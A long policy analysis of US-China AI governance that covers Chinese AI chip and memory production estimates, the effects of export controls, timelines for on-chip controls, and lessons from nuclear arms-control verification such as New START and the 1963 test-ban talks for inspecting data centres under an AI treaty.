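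VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither country wants to be constrained. McGuire still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of CSET also saw a conversation about risk as the most realistic short-term goal.

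The sceptics are probably right about the near future, since both governments accepted only what required almost no sacrifice. Neither gave up a chip, a model or a weapon, or agreed to let the other check anything. The arrangements are therefore easy to keep in good times, and keeping them so far is little evidence that they will last. The incident channel is more likely than most forms of cooperation to survive a dispute, because a warning about a runaway AI agent would be useful even to a government that trusted the other in nothing else. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the two governments don't renew it, the first serious AI accident afterwards would show whether they still use the channel.

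## What happens when chip production spreads

American leverage over China's AI industry depends on China being unable to make enough good AI chips. If Chinese factories begin to make enough of them, the United States will have much less to withhold or offer in a negotiation, whatever happens to its alliances or the trade truce.

### The argument that time is limited

Many writers on hardware controls think governments have only a limited period in which to set them up. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

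1. Hardware controls need concentrated production, with a few firms in a few friendly countries making the world's advanced chips.
2. States that cannot buy those chips invest in making their own.
3. Once a second supply chain exists, the countries that run the first one can no longer set terms for everybody else.
4. Governments therefore have to install the mechanisms they want before production spreads.

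*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that denying China chips gives it a stronger economic reason to build a supply chain free of American technology. The paper said this would be extremely difficult, but that success would reduce both the two countries' dependence on each other and anyone's ability to govern AI through compute. Ansari adds that the hardware features that would take longest to develop are also the ones that most need a manufacturer willing to install them.

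### Few factories and few owners

Chip production can be concentrated in a few factories or within one group of allies, and each kind of concentration helps a different kind of control. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Having so few plants makes inspection easier, and it matters little to inspectors which countries the plants are in. Export controls depend instead on who owns the plants, because a government can only withhold chips made by its own firms or its allies' firms.

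A Chinese supply chain would add a few large plants to the inspectors' list, all of which would take years to build and be easy to see by satellite. They would also give China a source of chips that the US government could not cut off. The first premise is therefore true of export controls and of any feature the US government orders Nvidia to install, but much less true of inspections under a treaty. Inspectors would lose track of production only if it spread to many more countries.

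### How many chips China can print

An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory that feeds them data. China has made more progress on the dies than on the memory. In *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, estimate what China could produce with its imported lithography machines.

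ASML shipped 129 argon fluoride immersion machines in 2024, and an estimated 90 or so went to China. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, one machine can make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and on these machines the dozen or so finest layers take two to four passes each. Ninety machines could therefore process roughly 2 million wafers a year if they did every step, and more if older machines handled the coarser layers. AEI puts the total at "several million".

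This is a ceiling, because no machine runs all year without stopping, and many of the dies would not work. The share that do is called the yield. AEI cites an estimate that yields could be as low as 20% on the 5-nanometre process under development at SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, and that the process would cost 40–50% more than TSMC's. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the size in Huawei's newest AI chip, and each chip uses two, so even at a 20% yield, 2 million wafers would be enough for 28 million chips. Huawei will make far fewer than that this year, so lithography cannot be its main constraint.

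Other equipment is scarcer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC will be able to make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, or 720,000 a year. Huawei's Ascend AI chips have to share that capacity with phone processors and other products. SemiAnalysis nevertheless expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

### The shortage of memory

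The main bottleneck is now high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, just before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of that supply in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, with memory from several sources:

- 750,000 use ordinary memory, which is slower and suits only some of the work of running a model.
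- 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory from the stockpile or smuggled in during 2025.
- 80,000 use memory smuggled in during 2026.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

The last figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer yet made high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it was shipping.

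Prices also point to a shortage. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says Chinese AI chips rose 20–50% in price in two months because of the cost of memory. Huawei now lists its best Ascend card at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of around $20,000 when it compared the chip's value for money with Nvidia's.

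### Why the estimates differ

The published figures for 2026 look inconsistent mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Quantity in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEI | Logic dies that China's machines could print | Millions, including Huawei's target of 1.6 million | China has 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry |
| Epoch AI | Finished Huawei chips | 1.5 million | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
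| CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) | Finished Huawei chips, middle scenario | 1 million | Under 3% of Nvidia's computing power |
| Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* | Huawei's newest chips only | 750,000 | Under 1% of US competitors' computing power |
| DIGITIMES | High-end chips from all Chinese vendors | 2.1 million | About 13% of units sold worldwide |

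AEI estimates how many dies China could print because it wants further restrictions on chipmaking machines, and spare capacity is the best argument for them. The lower estimates start from finished chips, which also need memory and packaging. Die counts are also easy to mistake for chip counts. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, contains two dies, so Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of them. That target comes from a Bloomberg story, carried in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), which says the total includes dies Huawei already had in stock. TSMC had made many of those, so reaching the target would not prove that SMIC could print that many itself.

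The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, seems to have set the number of chips too low in the figures it published in December 2025. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of 2026, already more than half of CFR's total for the year. Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments of the newest model only in the second half (*Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026).

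The correction hardly changes Huawei's share of computing power. Epoch AI measures chips by how many Nvidia H100s, a 2022 model, would do the same work on paper. By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei's share is at most 6%. Counting units, as DIGITIMES does, makes China look much closer because weak chips count as much as strong ones.

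### How fast the gap could close

Huawei's output will grow, but so will Nvidia's. Epoch AI forecasts that with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030, which is 14 to 20 times what it makes today from all sources but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

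Even with better memory supplies, Huawei would still be held back by the chips themselves. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking one layer of logic on top of another. It is using the technique first in phone chips, from 2026, and plans to bring it to its AI chips in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the tools that bond the layers together.

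Some developments since these forecasts favour China. Huawei announced in September that its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory, but CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can afford to expand. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) puts CXMT's third-quarter revenue at about $17.8 billion, more than seven times that of a year earlier, partly because of the worldwide memory shortage.

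### Do the controls hasten self-sufficiency?

The second premise has strong support if it means only that China is investing heavily in chips. It is harder to establish whether American controls caused this investment. China created a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022, a few months before the United States imposed its main controls. But the United States had cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers for several months in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so Chinese planners had already seen what American restrictions could do.

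Export controls can make a country's existing ambition to produce its own chips more urgent. Before the restrictions, TSMC made Huawei's best chips, and Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia's. The controls gave Chinese manufacturers customers who had no better choice. According to Epoch AI, this could improve Huawei's software, because AI laboratories that have to use its Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can then fix. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, failed to train one model on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. In April 2026 it released another model, V4, which it had optimised to run on them.

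Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* concludes that American companies should sell China highly capable chips, though not their best, to weaken China's incentive to replace them. CSIS research cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly warned that Chinese firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts, making export controls less effective over time.

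In a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, as Ansari summarises it, very strict controls backfire because they speed up the rival's innovation, and very lax ones let the rival keep evading them. The most effective controls have carefully calibrated enforcement and cost the regulated firms an amount they can manage. The model can show that strict controls might backfire, but not that today's controls are strict enough to do so, which depends on how well a rival can turn money into chips.

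Suppose being denied chips leads a government to double its spending on chipmaking, but a ban on foreign machines means each yuan buys only a third as much progress. Its industry then advances at two-thirds of the speed it would have without controls. If enough machines get through that each yuan buys two-thirds as much, the industry advances a third faster than it would have. Controls on chips encourage a rival to invest, and controls on chipmaking machines make that investment less productive, so the worst combination for the United States would be a strict ban on chips with a leaky ban on machines. AEI thinks the present rules come too close to this and therefore favours restricting older machines and their servicing.

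Defenders of the controls point to their results. CFR calculates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, which limit its memory, lithography and die quality. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* is more cautious and says the controls can at best slow Chinese efforts.

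The two sides are partly measuring different outcomes. Without the controls, China would probably have more AI chips, because Nvidia would sell them and TSMC would make Huawei's, but a weaker chip industry of its own. The controls may therefore have reduced China's computing power while increasing its independence. Someone worried about the next Chinese model will care most about computing power, but how long hardware controls last depends more on China's independence.

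Loosening the controls now might not reverse the effect. When Washington approved the H200 for China in December 2025, CFR interpreted Beijing's reluctance to accept American chips as a negotiating tactic. A year later, Chinese firms had placed few orders, and Beijing requires them to seek approval even for Nvidia chips that American law allows. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Global Times, 2026) cites Chinese industry observers who consider the move to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in promoting that claim, but Beijing's purchasing policy is consistent with it. This evidence does not show whether unrestricted sales in 2022 would have kept Chinese firms dependent on Nvidia.

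### How much production is enough

As a second supply chain developed, the first coalition would lose its power over some matters long before others. The third premise leaves out this intermediate period because it considers only whether a second supply chain exists.

It would keep its advantage in total computing power the longest. At 4% of Nvidia's output, Huawei cannot supply enough chips for Chinese companies to match American ones in both training models and serving customers around the world. A limit on the size of training runs is much easier to break. Suppose China put a year's production of Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, into one training run for 90 days, and the chips averaged 40% of their rated speed. The run would use about 2.7 × 10^27 operations, some 270 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory could reach 37 times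 the threshold. Huawei's software might not be able to handle such a run today, but a supplier far too small to close the gap in total computing power could still make enough chips to exceed a limit on training runs.

American influence over Chinese data centres is already shrinking. Baptista and Pan report that Nvidia had 34% of China's market for AI chips in the first half of 2026, while the five largest Chinese suppliers together had 47%. A reporting feature in American chips would miss about half of the AI chips sold there.

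American influence over countries other than China should last longer, because Chinese manufacturers cannot yet meet demand at home and so have few chips to export. Once they had a surplus, a Gulf state could refuse American conditions and buy from Huawei instead, and having that option would help it bargain for easier terms.

### The deployment timeline

Whether governments have enough time also depends on how long the mechanisms would take. Ansari relies on an estimate from Aarne and colleagues' 2024 work on secure AI chips, which is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls and that the chips would take another 4 years to spread.

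If work began in January 2027, development would finish between the middle of 2028 and the start of 2031, and wide coverage would follow between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. These dates assume that the firms cooperate and that nothing goes seriously wrong. No law yet requires anyone to start the work.

Deploying a chip feature takes years because new chips have to outnumber old ones. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, chips without it would make up a sixteenth of the total after four years. Faster growth would shorten the wait, but the chips already sold would still exist.

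Current forecasts of Chinese production end before these dates. Epoch AI is fairly confident that Huawei will still be well behind in 2030, but by 2032 China may have its own advanced lithography machines and several years' experience of stacking logic. A programme on this schedule might finish in time to cover most chips outside China, but probably not most of those inside China unless Beijing agreed to put equivalent features in its own chips.

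Some simpler mechanisms could come sooner:

- **Location checks by software.** Ansari cites research that puts the cost of the signal-delay method at under $1 million over several years.
- **Existing counters.** Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations to help engineers find faults. Regulators could use the counts where data centres cooperate, but an owner who wanted to cheat could tamper with them.
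- **A chip registry.** Manufacturers would give each chip an identity and record where it goes, which needs more engineering but no new science.
- **Inspection of factories and data centres.** This needs no change to the chips at all.

The limited time is therefore a good reason to start research on tamper-resistant chips soon. But hardware governance may still be possible if the research comes late, because inspectors could do part of the work.

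### Limits that weaken without a rival

Limits on compute would become less effective even if China never built another chip factory. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability each year, then after four years a developer could stay under a cap of 10^27 operations and reach a capability that originally required 1.6 × 10^28. Developers can also train a large model without releasing it, then use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how Tencent and other Chinese companies used better software to train strong models on chips that the export controls did not cover.

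Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to find. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in principle have been split into 58 runs of 10^22 operations, each of which would escape a reporting rule set just above that level. A later model, INTELLECT-1, needed its scattered computers to synchronise only once every 38 minutes, which left little network traffic for a monitor to notice. Besides counting chips, a treaty would have to lower its thresholds regularly and test what models can do.

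### A treaty between two chipmaking powers

With two supply chains, neither side could enforce a limit by refusing to sell chips to the other. The two sides could still verify a limit if each could inspect the other's chips and factories. Each country would declare how many wafers its factories processed, how many working dies came out and where the finished chips went, and inspectors would check that the numbers matched.

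Yield, the share of dies that work, would be the weak point in verifying a factory's output. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 140 dies on each, would produce 280,000 working dies at a declared yield of 20%. If the true yield is 25%, it produces 350,000, and the owner can hide 70,000 dies a month, enough for 35,000 two-die chips. Inspectors would need to test samples themselves or watch the testing line. They could also count memory stacks. A version of Huawei's newest chip uses four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 35,000 hidden chips of that kind would leave 140,000 stacks missing from the count. That check fails for chips that use ordinary memory, which goes into too many other products to track.

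Separate supply chains would remove one obstacle to such a treaty. China would install its own chips, so it would not have to fear an American off-switch. Each side would also have factories to open to the other, so inspection would be reciprocal. But if China had as much computing power as the United States, it could catch up faster after breaking a pause, and in Gan's model that leaves less time to detect a breach.

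The two powers would also have to agree on conditions for sales to everyone else, since either could undercut the other's. The United States and the Soviet Union reached such an agreement on nuclear exports. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the two superpowers and five other suppliers began meeting in London, and they agreed on common export conditions within a few years. Both superpowers had complete nuclear industries, and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. China, which was not in the group, later helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Before Washington and Beijing could reach a similar agreement on AI chips, they would have to see the same buyers as threats.

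## How verification weakens when relations worsen

If the United States and China each made their own chips, a treaty between them would depend on inspections, and inspectors learn things they did not come to check. A government can tolerate a competitor learning these things more easily than a likely enemy, so it tends to allow less access as relations worsen.

### Enough access, but not too much

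Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse unrestricted inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They use this problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off, to explain why states keep arming when an agreed limit would save both sides money. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

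The inspecting state needs a minimum level of access to be convinced that its rival is complying. There is also a maximum the inspected state can allow without tempting the inspector to attack or out-arm it. If that maximum is higher than the minimum, any level of access between them can support a deal. If it is lower, no level of access will work, even if both governments want a deal.

Coe and Vaynman derive these limits from a bargaining model. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs k a year and has a chance λ of succeeding in that year. If it does not succeed, inspectors have a chance τ of catching it. The deal saves the two sides a total of S by avoiding a conflict, and the cheat loses its share of that saving once its rival finds out. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if its rival caught and punished it. Cheating does not pay if

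δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where δ is the discount factor, as in Powell's model.

For example, if the total stake is worth 10, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2 and k is 0.1, and a conflict would leave the inspecting state with 6 and its rival with 2, then S is 2. With the weapon, the rival would get 7 from a conflict instead of 2. We also assume that each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection requires access that shifts 0.15 units of the value of a conflict to the inspecting state. G is then 5 + 1.5τ, and inspectors need at least a 38% chance of detection to deter cheating.

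The safety threshold depends on what each state could gain by leaving the deal. Each year under the deal produces a stake of 1 for the two states to divide. The inspecting state could leave and attack using what it had learned, which is worth 5.4 + 1.35τ today. The inspected state could refuse inspections and arm openly, which is worth 2.6. If the values of these two options add up to more than 10, no division of the stake can keep both states in the deal. This happens when the chance of detection exceeds 74%.

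The model has no term for hostility, but hostility would plausibly raise two of its quantities: what a state gains from a new weapon when it expects a war, and what its rival gains from knowing where to strike. Raising both moves the two marks closer together until they cross.

| Relations | Rival's payoff with the weapon | Advantage to the inspecting state per 10 points of detection | Assurance mark | Safety mark |
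|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 | 0.15 | 38% | 74% |
| Tense | 7.5 | 0.175 | 47% | 58% |
| Hostile | 8 | 0.2 | 57% | 46% |

These numbers are only an illustration, and hostility can also make a deal on inspections easier to reach. If a conflict would harm each side by 0.5 more in the hostile case, a 50% chance of detection would again satisfy both, because the deal would spare them greater losses. Rivals who dread a war may have more room to agree on inspections than rivals who expect to win one with few losses. Only one side can arm in this example, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both can.

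Iraq in the 1990s resembles the hostile case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off, but this is harder to establish because Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone.

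Inspections can worry a government even when the inspectors come from a friendly country. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France relied on a British guarantee against Germany, and British officials feared that French inspectors would see how weak that guarantee was.

### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

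In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the trade-off to AI. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A jointly run office would compare the operators' records with lists of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. The deal would warn each side of the other's progress without capping it. Daley thinks it is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

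The records that would show compliance would also show a good deal else.

| What inspectors might ask for | What they would be checking | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips and how they are connected | Whether the site could carry out a large undeclared run | How much computing the state could mobilise in a crisis, and where its bottlenecks are |
| How busy the chips are over time | Whether a run went over the threshold | How often the laboratory runs experiments and how often its equipment fails |
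| Network traffic | Whether several sites are training one model | Which sites support military or intelligence work |
| The training workload | Whether the run matches its declaration | How the laboratory builds its models |

How much an inspection exposes a state depends partly on what else happens at the site. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and unlike anything civilian, so an inspector can count silos without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the surrounding plant may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places data centres between the two. They are as conspicuous as silos from outside, but the same chips might serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI facilities away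 from other sensitive equipment, which would make later inspections less dangerous.

The United States would probably gain more from inspections than China, and China would probably risk more. During the Cold War, American officials believed that Moscow could already learn from America's open society much of what the United States would need inspectors to find out in the Soviet Union. They therefore favoured inspections, and the Soviet government resisted them. Today, American companies announce many of their data centres and local newspapers cover disputes over the centres' power and water, while China is more secretive.

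Capable AI makes the records more revealing. A rival could use it to combine a simple daily count of running chips with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research, and infer when a new model was due. The rival could also store the counts and analyse them again in five years with better systems. The inspected government therefore has to consider what those future systems might find when it decides how much access to allow today.

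### How suspicion feeds on itself

Daley argues that these problems form a loop:

1. A government afraid of spying limits the data it gives inspectors.
2. Its rival, with less data, becomes less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

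Better monitoring technology provides more assurance from the same data, but it also reveals more secrets, so the inspected government may respond by releasing less data. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

No one has yet monitored data centres under a treaty, so the loop is an inference from older arms control. Its third step matters most, because a doubt does little damage unless somebody can use it to block the agreement. A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators who say the proof is inadequate can stop it. Chinese leaders do not face such a vote, but their military and security services would have to let the inspectors in. The loop would be weaker for an informal exchange of information that needs no legislature's approval, though a later government could abandon that exchange more easily.

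### Three inspections or seven

Arguments over how much proof is enough can be mostly political even when they look technical. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the sites where the ground had shaken. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year. The Americans had started by asking for about 20 and had come down to seven.

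As Daley points out, neither number came from a scientific calculation. Better seismology helped the Americans lower their demand, but it could not determine how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments left 100 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. A government might accept a 27% chance if it thought a few secret tests would change little, but reject even a 53% chance if it thought they could decide a war.

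Opponents of the nuclear test ban also pointed out that a bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity shakes the ground less, so a country might be able to hide its tests. Estimates of how practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and how much a cheat would lose if caught.

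The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the treaty's wording, so a compromise on five inspections a year might not have saved the full ban. In August 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to verify on site, and both countries kept testing underground for decades.

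An AI agreement would raise similar questions. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, with what probability and how soon. Even in Gan's model of a pause, the minimum chance of detection depends on assumptions about how much governments value survival and control. Objections that exposed real defects in a proposed standard might sound like objections from people who opposed any agreement.

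### New START

The longest recent test of inspections between rivals is New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

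The two countries exchanged full declarations of these forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed them. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on a missile, which inspectors could check at the base. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that such checks mostly involved simple measurements.

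The treaty lost its parts one at a time, for different reasons.

| Date | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Both sides stopped inspections but kept exchanging data | The pandemic |
| February 2021 | They extended the treaty by five years | Both governments wanted to keep it |
| August 2022 | Russia refused to let inspections resume | The war in Ukraine and Western sanctions |
| February 2023 | Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data | The war in Ukraine |
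| February 2026 | The treaty expired | The treaty's own terms |
| Since then | The two sides have agreed no new limits | Disputes over Ukraine, China and the terms of a new deal |

Inspections stopped because of the pandemic, but the pandemic does not explain why they never restarted. Inspectors could have travelled again by the summer of 2022. Russia then said that sanctions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States while Americans could still reach Russia. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of inspections to 2023, which makes the war look like the whole cause, but by then there had been none for almost three years. The pandemic still made the political break easier, because Russia could decline to restart inspections without having to expel anyone.

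Vladimir Putin's explanation for the suspension closely matches Coe and Vaynman's theory. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In the same speech he accused Western specialists of helping Ukrainian drones attack Russian bomber bases, which the treaty opened to inspection. If he believed this, the treaty required more inspection than he thought Russia could safely allow. He may also have wanted to put pressure on Washington over its aid to Ukraine, and outsiders could not have distinguished a sincere fear from a bargaining tactic. Even if the pandemic had not already halted inspections, they would probably have ended by February 2023, since his objection applied to any American visit.

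New START's limits on nuclear weapons lasted longer than the means of checking them. Inspections stopped almost three years before Russia suspended its participation, and both Russia and the United States said they kept to the limits after the suspension. But Trump called the treaty "grossly violated" in 2026, and without declarations or visits Russia had no easy way to show that its warheads were within the limit.

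The treaty's terms set its end date and allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, implied that a second extension would have been illegal, but added that it would not have benefited the United States anyway. Either country could still have kept the limits voluntarily. Putin had offered in September 2025 to do so for a year if the United States did the same, and Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*.

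Trump wants any new nuclear arms agreement to include China. China has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and refuses to join on those terms. Russia says that if China is included, Britain and France should be too. As with the INF Treaty, an agreement between two countries lost support in Washington partly because a third country was building up its forces outside it.

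### What is left between Washington and Moscow

No agreement now limits American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and New START's inspections and declarations have ended. A 1988 agreement requires the two countries to warn each other of missile launches. It does not depend on New START, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it. On the day New START expired, the two governments agreed to resume high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021.

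The two sides may also have had an informal understanding. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. That period ended in August, when Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the handshake deal changed either side's plans.

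The Shenzhen summit in November did little to fill the gap. Trump, Xi and Putin promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a channel for crises, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China still insists that the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals before it accepts limits.

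Experts told Reuters in February that each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. Each would have less information about the other's plans than it had under the treaty, and might build more to prepare for the worst case.

### Watching without permission

The history of arms control also offers some reason for optimism, because some monitoring needs no consent. Coe and Vaynman trace the first American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles to satellites. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, when neither side could watch the other well enough from outside. Similar talks led to an agreement in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count silos. A country cannot end satellite monitoring by refusing visas to inspectors, though it can hide some things from satellites.

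Satellites could find large data centres and estimate their power supply, which would help catch a state that left a site out of its declaration. Their images would not show whether the chips inside were training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Spies and hackers might find out, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they could do so reliably for every computation in a rival's data centres. Outside monitoring would therefore work much better for a limit on the number or size of data centres than for a limit on what they compute.

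Harack and colleagues test their proposals against four pessimistic assumptions, and each affects how much of this experience applies to AI:

- **Training works almost as well when scattered across many sites.** Satellites would then have to find small data centres as well as large ones, so outside monitoring would lose much of its value.
- **Algorithms improve quickly.** A run too small for inspectors to notice could produce a dangerous model, so the access that was enough when the treaty began might not stay enough.
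- **Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.** Inspectors would then be more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the treaty.
- **Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.** Governments could not protect their most sensitive sites simply by exempting them.

The first two raise the assurance mark, and the last two lower the safety mark. Together they amount to something close to the hostile case, even before relations worsen.

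### Checking without looking

Another hope is to reveal less for each unit of assurance. Negotiators of the INF Treaty managed this at a missile factory with a sensor that could recognise banned missiles as they left without exposing the design of permitted ones. The checking equipment and shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would do something similar with computations:

1. Equipment in the data centre turns a record of each computation into a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it.
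2. The inspected state later sends the real data to the shared data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment and run the other side's secret tests on them.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Security features already in some leading chips, or new equipment on the data centre's network, could produce the commitments. If such a system halved what inspectors learned in the hostile case above, the assurance mark would fall from 57% to 49% and the safety mark would rise from 46% to 91%, making a deal possible again even if relations did not improve.

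That result depends on the system leaking as little as its designers intend. Daley cites recent work that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would hold across a whole treaty against a determined state. The scheme also needs people to inspect all the hardware at the start and devices to monitor it continuously afterwards. Privacy-preserving methods would give a government fewer reasons to leave, but it could still stop sending data to the shared centre as easily as Russia stopped sending declarations under New START.

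### Inspections in bad times

Some inspections have survived serious disputes. American and Russian inspectors continued to visit each other's bases after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions. Russia also kept sending New START data and notices for most of the first year of its full-scale war in Ukraine. The exchange ended only after Russia began describing the United States as a participant in attacks on the Russian bases subject to inspection.

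Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political change can also lead adversaries to agree on limits, because a new leader or social unrest creates uncertainty. Governments that had expected the other side to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. By this account, a government should not assume that a rival's refusal of inspectors is permanent.

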